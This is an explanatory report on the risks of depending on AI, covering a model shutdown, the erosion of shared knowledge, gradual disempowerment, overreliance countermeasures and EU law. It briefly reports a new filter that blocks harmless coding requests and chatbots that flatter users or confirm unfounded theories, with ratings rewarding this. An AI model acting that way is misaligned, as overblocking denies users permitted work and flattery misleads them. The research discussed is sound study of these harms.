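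Anthropic's other models kept working after the Fable 5 shutdown. New sessions switched to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Software that sent requests directly to Fable 5 stopped working until its developers chose another model. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been testing Fable 5, according to mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ». Եվրոպան արձագանքում է Anthropic-ի կողմից իր Fable 5* (2026). Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that developers in India had also just begun experimenting with it.

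This was a mild test of dependence, because few people could have come to rely on the model in three days and the same company offered a good substitute. A hospital that had built its routines around a model for two years would have had much more trouble that weekend, especially if the order had covered every model the provider sold.

The model also came back slightly different. Its new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model had got worse. The article calls the suspension the first time that a government's intervention stopped general access to a model. Italy had done something similar to ChatGPT in 2023, but only within the country.

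Several European politicians called for home-grown AI, but companies have been slower to change. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence, and that the EU depends on outside suppliers for over 80% of key digital products and services. Each firm's choice may be sensible, since its own purchase hardly affects Europe's dependence, but if they all choose the same way, one foreign government can interrupt work across the continent.

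### When a provider retires a model

Providers also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, others because they had built their work around it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. They could switch to newer models, which were better at most tasks but behaved differently.

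Researchers may be unable to substitute a better model for one that a company has shut down, because repeating an experiment requires the original model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down its code-writing model Codex. About 100 academic papers had used Codex, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023). OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers after they objected.

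### How shared knowledge could shrink

People might not notice a slow decline in what their society knows, though they notice a service outage at once. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes how accurate AI could cause such a decline.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. The effort of learning produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but if she posts the solution on a public forum, she also helps everyone who runs into the bug later. She gains almost nothing from that public benefit, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to put in.

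Let X be the stock of general knowledge and Y the precision of someone's knowledge of their own case. In the simplest version of the model, the person's expected gain is

G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort,

where G is the probability that a judgement is close enough to the truth. Because the model multiplies the two probabilities, knowing your own case is worthless if you have no general knowledge. The precision Y has three parts:

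Y = what the person already knows + what effort adds + what AI adds.

AI advice tailored to the person improves what people know about their own cases without any effort on their part. Each further improvement in that knowledge is worth less than the last, so the better the AI, the less reason people have to learn for themselves. When they learn less, they also contribute less to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Part of that shared knowledge goes out of date every year, as new diseases appear and software changes. The next generation inherits less of it, which makes learning about their own cases less useful, so they make even less effort.

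This spiral can stop at a lower level or continue to zero, depending on how strongly people reduce their effort when learning benefits them less. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of effort. If it is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a society whose general knowledge falls below that point loses the rest. If the AI is also accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. An elasticity of 4 is very high. At that level, people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the benefit of a little more effort halved.

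More accurate AI can make people worse off even without a tipping point. At first, better advice improves decisions a lot and people still learn a good deal. Once the advice is good, improving it further helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some level and then falls.

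### A toy calculation

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from the paper. Suppose a tenth of a society's general knowledge goes out of date each year, so that

next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + new contributions.

The stock stops changing when yearly contributions equal the tenth of it that is lost each year. With contributions of 1 a year, the stock settles at 1/0.1 = 10. If people start using AI and contribute only 0.4 a year, it eventually settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4.

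Now suppose people's benefit is the stock multiplied by how well they know their own case, and that AI raises that knowledge from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Stock | Knowledge of own case | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| When AI arrives | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 10 years later | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 years later | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Long run | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

If we ignore the effort they save, people are better off for 12 years and worse off after that. Anyone who judged the technology by its first decade would call it a success. If people also stopped contributing altogether once the stock fell below 5, they would stop in the 18th year, and the stock would then decline towards zero.

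The result depends heavily on how far contributions fall. If they fell to 0.6 instead of 0.4, the long-run benefit would be 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and AI would leave people permanently better off.

### Fewer public questions and fewer visits

Programmers have long used Stack Overflow, a website where they answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms, according to research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that Kallel and El Louadi (2026) discuss in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. Activity has kept falling since. The study also found that experienced users posted less and that the average quality of posts did not change much, so people were not just taking beginners' questions to chatbots. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and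 wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company wikis that researchers can't see. Even then, the next programmer with the same bug can't find the solution by searching. If a provider trains its models on those chats, the knowledge survives in a form that the company controls.

Publishers also risk losing visitors. Sadeddine and colleagues note that websites tolerated search engines copying their pages because the engines sent them visitors, and that chatbots don't do the same. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits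 to pages that had one. The summaries appear more often for some kinds of question than for others, which could explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%.

The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* reports that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. The comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so AI is unlikely to account for the whole fall.

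These figures measure questions and visits. They fit the early steps of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which people contribute less and have less reason to contribute. They don't show that the stock of knowledge has fallen, or that AI advice has become less useful as a result.

### Objections to the model

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi stress that the paper does not measure this elasticity, and they expect it to vary a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a chatbot answers well. The Stone Center, Acemoglu's own research centre, summarises the paper in *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) and accepts that where training is mandatory, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

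Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicted the structures of huge numbers of proteins, and any biologist can use the results. AI might also make sharing easier, by turning a programmer's private fix into a clear public guide. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in an extension of their model where AI generates new data. They find that the same forces still operate unless that data is a perfect substitute for human effort, but that general knowledge no longer falls to zero. The objection is therefore stronger against the prediction of total collapse than against the prediction of a decline.

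Another criticism is that the model can't represent new kinds of knowledge, such as skill in judging AI output, so it counts what people lose but not what they might gain. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. In real life, older people teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that adding this to the model would change its results on stability.

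Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised similar alarms before. Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. This record is a reason for some scepticism about the alarm over AI, though they acknowledge that AI, unlike those inventions, can do the reasoning itself.

Another weak point in the model is its assumption that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A correct warning not to take ibuprofen would help the woman with the tablets even if she knew nothing about how it affects blood pressure. Somebody has to keep finding out which drugs interact, but governments and drug companies pay researchers to do that, so this knowledge doesn't depend on what patients learn while looking after themselves. The model fits a forum like Stack Overflow, where volunteers share what they happened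 to learn, much better than it fits pharmacology.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Plotkin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. AI models trained on text written by earlier models can become less accurate and less varied, a problem known as model collapse. In Plotkin's model, people choose whether to do a task themselves, use AI or not do it at all. AI there benefits individuals at first, but eventually makes everyone worse off for the most important types of task. The agreement between the two theoretical models is weak evidence, because both assume that AI uses up human work without fully replacing it.

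### Losing influence without anyone deciding it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of reasonable decisions to let AI do more. In their view, governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because of elections and laws, but also because they have always needed people to run them. A government needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. If AI can do their work, a government has less to fear from ignoring them.

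The argument applies to decisions because a person can keep the formal power to decide when she can no longer understand what she is deciding. As AI assessments grow in number and complexity, the official who approves them can understand fewer of them, much as the software reviewers in an earlier section approved more and more code without comment. An agency that insists on human judgement faces the same pressure to speed up as the firms in the previous section.

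It applies to information because citizens would need AI to work out what the agency was doing before they could challenge it. If AI also wrote most of what they read, it would influence what they wanted from their government. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. A public that understands less is less able to demand rules that would keep people involved, and companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against such rules. The researchers believe this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even without an AI system that seeks power or a person who plans the outcome.

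One objection is that AI that faithfully serves its users would give people more influence. A voter could ask it to read a 900-page budget and tell her which parts would hurt her. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or agency whose interests differ from the voter's can own an AI system that serves it faithfully. That seems right, but then the outcome depends on who has good AI, and governments can influence that.

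It is also doubtful that people's influence depends so much on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. But pensioners live in societies that still rely on other people's work, and nobody knows how secure votes and property would be in a society that hardly needed human workers.

The biggest problem with the argument is the lack of evidence on how quickly the loss would happen or how likely it is. The argument outlines how the loss could happen but includes no estimate of how probable each step is, and people might notice and change course at many points. Early signs, such as officials relying more on AI, would look much the same whether the process continued or stopped there.

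### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* later helped to study disempowerment in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a person as disempowered if talking to an AI system leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. They used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to cause these effects.

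| Effect | Example | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude decides for a user whether their partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a personal message that the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 such conversations.

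In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with more potential for disempowerment received higher ratings. A provider that trained on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI did with flattery. Conversations with this potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

The table counts conversations that could have caused harm. The researchers usually could not tell what the user believed or did afterwards, so the number of people harmed could be much lower. The count could also leave out some harm, because a user who asks a simple question and acts on a plausible wrong answer may show no sign of disempowerment in the conversation. Anthropic's models rated the conversations, and the results may not hold for other companies' chatbots.

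The low rates are also little reassurance about institutions, because a sample of people chatting with Claude would not include an official who approves 500 AI recommendations a day without reading them.

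## Which measures reduce the risks?

To help an official who approves 500 AI recommendations a day, a designer could redesign the screen she works on, her employer could train her or rearrange her work, and lawmakers could impose duties on the company behind the system. Researchers have run many experiments on design and a few on training, but there is much less evidence about the measures that employers and governments control.

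### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature meant to reduce overreliance by making people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features on 199 people. The first made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, then let them change theirs. The second made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

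Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three quarters of the questions. The table compares people who had a forcing feature with people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, and with people who had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
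| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but it did not improve accuracy overall. By these averages, people with forcing must have scored about five percentage points lower when the AI was right (67% instead of 72%). If so, forcing would have lowered their accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This rough estimate suggests that forcing suits unreliable systems, or decisions where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

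The forcing designs burdened users only slightly in this experiment. Users rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also wanted to use the system less, but that difference could have been due to chance. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that committing to an answer works better than simply waiting.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-participant study of AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the advice. Extra thought may not help people who can't judge the case themselves.

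Forcing may also be harder to apply to long documents than to single choices. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI drafts, some with planted errors, along with the AI's plan for writing each one. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but the group given only those questions missed significantly fewer errors than just one other group, the one given only the "what if" questions. The difference from people who did neither exercise was not significant. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was the least accurate of the four. Participants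 found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it did not measurably help them.

### Hints, clarifying questions and signs of doubt

Giving students a hint before the answer, as the mathematics tutor in Turkish schools did, mainly protects their learning. Someone reviewing an answer is probably better off seeing the full working. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog*, people followed fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no working, and fewer still when they saw all of it.

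Clarifying questions address a different risk, that the chatbot answers a question the user did not quite ask. The woman with the blood pressure tablets, for example, needs the chatbot to ask which tablets she takes. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can also make people less watchful. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements, for example by recommending a lock with a two-week delivery time.

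| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked about (60%) than a flaw elsewhere (43%), perhaps because they assumed the assistant had dealt with that part properly.

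The researchers planted the same number of errors with and without clarifying questions, so this experiment measured the drawback of the questions but not their main benefit, which should be better answers. By these figures, people would accept fewer errors overall if the questions cut the share of flawed answers by more than a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Asking about the woman's tablets would probably reduce them that much, but asking whether she prefers a short or long answer would not.

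Warning people that an answer may be wrong could help them decide which answers to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test, and an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light beside each piece of advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other doctors, though the data are compatible with a gain as small as 1.4 points.

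The rating came from three other models, so this measure requires three more queries per answer. It may also work less well outside the experiment. Other models can easily spot an error that a researcher has planted, but models naturally make many of the same mistakes. When they share a mistake, the light would be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

General warnings to be sceptical of AI are easy to give, but they may not help. Paderborn University's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI system that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

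Providers have a commercial reason to prefer clarifying questions to forcing, since users like the questions. They also have a commercial reason not to measure whether users still check the answers afterwards.

### What training changes

AI literacy courses teach people how language models work and where they fail. This should help people judge answers, but many evaluations only ask how confident participants feel. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that students' confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08 out of 5, but the survey did not test whether they detected more of them. Confidence can mislead. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT the most.

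A randomised experiment found no benefit from giving students a short text about ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text made students reject more of the correct suggestions, so it may have done more harm than good.

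Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they tried out prompts, evaluated the answers and revised the prompts. Two days later, pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out essential details. Those from the workshop used 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% in the control group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. Pupils' self-ratings in questionnaires hardly predicted any of these results.

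Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. They did not retest the pupils later, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources. The study is promising evidence for a cheap measure, but weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

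Longer courses do not fully protect people from AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Errors planted in the advice for three cases lowered the doctors' average score by 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

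A much larger reported gain has the same problem. The abstract of KAUST's 2026 talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* credits AI literacy training with raising doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. This figure appears to come from the trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which researchers trained all 60 doctors and then randomly gave some of them access to a language model. Because every doctor received the training, the comparison measures the benefit of having the AI, not of the training.

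### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI protects people's skills and shows whether they still have them. Aviation has the longest experience with this. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors.

However, pilots' mental skills may be more at risk than their hand-flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Doctors and caseworkers should therefore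 practise forming judgements and noticing when something is wrong, as well as carrying out procedures.

Having people handle some cases without AI slows work and may worsen results on those cases. An organisation can largely avoid the worse results by letting people reach a decision unaided and then showing them the AI's answer.

### Reliance drills

In a reliance drill, an organisation slips deliberately flawed AI output into people's work to see whether they notice. The drill addresses overreliance. It also provides evidence of how well reviewers perform, which Ben Green thinks agencies should have before they depend on human oversight. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was not real.

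A one-off experiment in radiology shows how a drill could reveal that even experienced staff miss many of an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

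It is less clear that repeated drills improve performance. The closest large test used fake phishing emails, which many employers send to staff to see who clicks on the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system for eight months. The training that staff received after clicking lowered their failure rate by less than two percentage points. Employers should probably use drills mainly to measure performance, and change the work itself if the results are bad. Drills also take up staff time and reduce goodwill, especially if managers use them to punish people.

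### A plan for one hospital department

Suppose a radiology department has 12 doctors who read mammograms with an AI system that marks suspicious areas. The plan below is an illustration. No hospital has tested it, and its numbers are starting points.

| Measure | How often | What the department records |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors record a finding before they see the AI's | One half-day session per doctor each week | Unaided accuracy, once outcomes are known |
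| Archived scans with planted AI errors, mixed with correct ones | 5 flawed and 15 correct per doctor each quarter | Share of errors caught and of right answers overturned |
| The AI rereads 200 archived scans | Monthly and after every update | Any answers that have changed |
| A senior doctor re-examines 50 decisions that overruled the AI | Every quarter | Share of the corrections that were right |
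| Everyone works with the AI switched off | Half a day, twice a year | Delays, backlog and problems with the written fallback |

The planted cases should be old scans with known outcomes, filed under fictional patient names, and the software must stop any report on them from leaving the department. The doctor should learn the truth straight after signing the report. At two minutes a scan, a drill of 20 scans takes each doctor 40 minutes a quarter.

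The department can use these records in the formula for human review from an earlier section to decide whether to change its review process. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctors catch 70% of its errors, and they overturn 3% of its right answers. The error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 4.35%, so review helps. If the doctors catch only 50% of the errors, the rate is 5.35%, slightly worse than without review. The department should then change how it reviews, for example by having all doctors record a finding before they see the AI's.

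With 60 planted errors a quarter, the department's estimated catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so a single bad quarter is weak evidence of a decline. For one doctor, who sees 20 planted errors a year, the margin is about 20 points, too wide to rank doctors against each other. Doctors may also be more alert during drills because errors are more common in them than in ordinary work, so the results probably overstate the department's usual catch rate.

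The written fallback plan covers loss of service. It should state who can decide to switch to manual work, which scans can wait, and whom to call, and the department should keep a copy on paper. If the department reads 140 scans a day with the AI and can read 120 without it, each day of an outage adds 20 scans to the backlog, so after a week the department has to arrange extra sessions or send scans elsewhere. If the plan lists a second AI system as a backup, the department should check whether both systems depend on the same hosting company.

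### What European law requires

Some of these measures overlap with legal duties in the European Union, although the law asks for less than the hospital plan does.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Applies since February 2025, but the 2026 Omnibus loosened it |
| Disclosure (AI Act, Article 50) | Applies since August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |
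| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Search-engine duties (Digital Services Act) | Apply only to services that the European Commission has designated |
| New product liability rules | Cover products sold for the first time after 9 December 2026 |

Article 4 originally required providers and organisations that use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Neither the original wording nor the looser one requires anyone to test whether training improves judgement, so an employer could hand out a text like the one that failed to help the school students.

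Article 50 is about deception. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. The 2026 Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply with the marking rule. Anyone who publishes deepfakes must label them. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules may help a reader who comes across an AI-written news article, but they do little for the woman with the tablets. She already knows she is using a chatbot, and Article 50 doesn't require the provider to tell her how often its answers are wrong or when the model has changed.

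The Digital Services Act could do more about changes that affect many people at once. It requires very large search engines to assess each year the risks they pose to society, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A search engine counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023, and in 2024 it questioned both about the risks of their AI features, including false answers.

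ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but in early 2026 the Commission was still examining whether to designate it. The duties begin only four months after a designation. The legal definition covers services that search, in principle, all websites, which fits a chatbot when it looks things up but not when it answers from what it learned in training. Users often can't tell which of the two produced an answer.

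### Who is liable for a false answer?

Liability gives providers a reason to prevent errors but leaves the method to them. So far, courts have dealt mostly with people defamed by a chatbot rather than users misled by one. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated a post on Grok's account as xAI's own statement. Because the order was interim, it did not award compensation.

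An American court had reached a different result in May 2025, when it rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the company's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because the journalist had not believed the answer.

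If the woman became ill after following a chatbot's advice, the EU's new product liability rules might help her. Under these rules, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't negligent. But information itself doesn't count as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled, under the older rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or the output of a faulty medical device. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

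### Who tests the answers?

A user can't measure a chatbot's error rate, and a provider can choose which of its own results to publish. Regular outside tests would address both problems, but they are rare. Artificial Analysis tests models often, but without the search tools and instructions used in the public products. The public broadcasters' study examined real assistants, but only for a limited period.

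For a year from mid-2024, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots every month. It asked each one about ten false claims in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true and as someone trying to spread it. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the problem it measures. With only 30 questions per chatbot in each test, a result of 35% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, which is too wide to follow one chatbot closely.

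Detecting a small decline in accuracy takes much larger tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a chatbot's error rate had risen from 9% to 12%, a tester would need to ask about 1,600 questions before the change and 1,600 after. Another AI model could grade short factual answers cheaply, with people checking a sample. Testing advice would cost far more because experts would have to judge it.

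Testers also need permission to run automated tests on the real product. As described earlier, a chatbot shows very different sources through its programming interface than on its website. But OpenAI's terms of use forbid automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. A tester who wants to know what the woman sees on her phone must type in thousands of questions by hand, break the terms, or ask the company for access.
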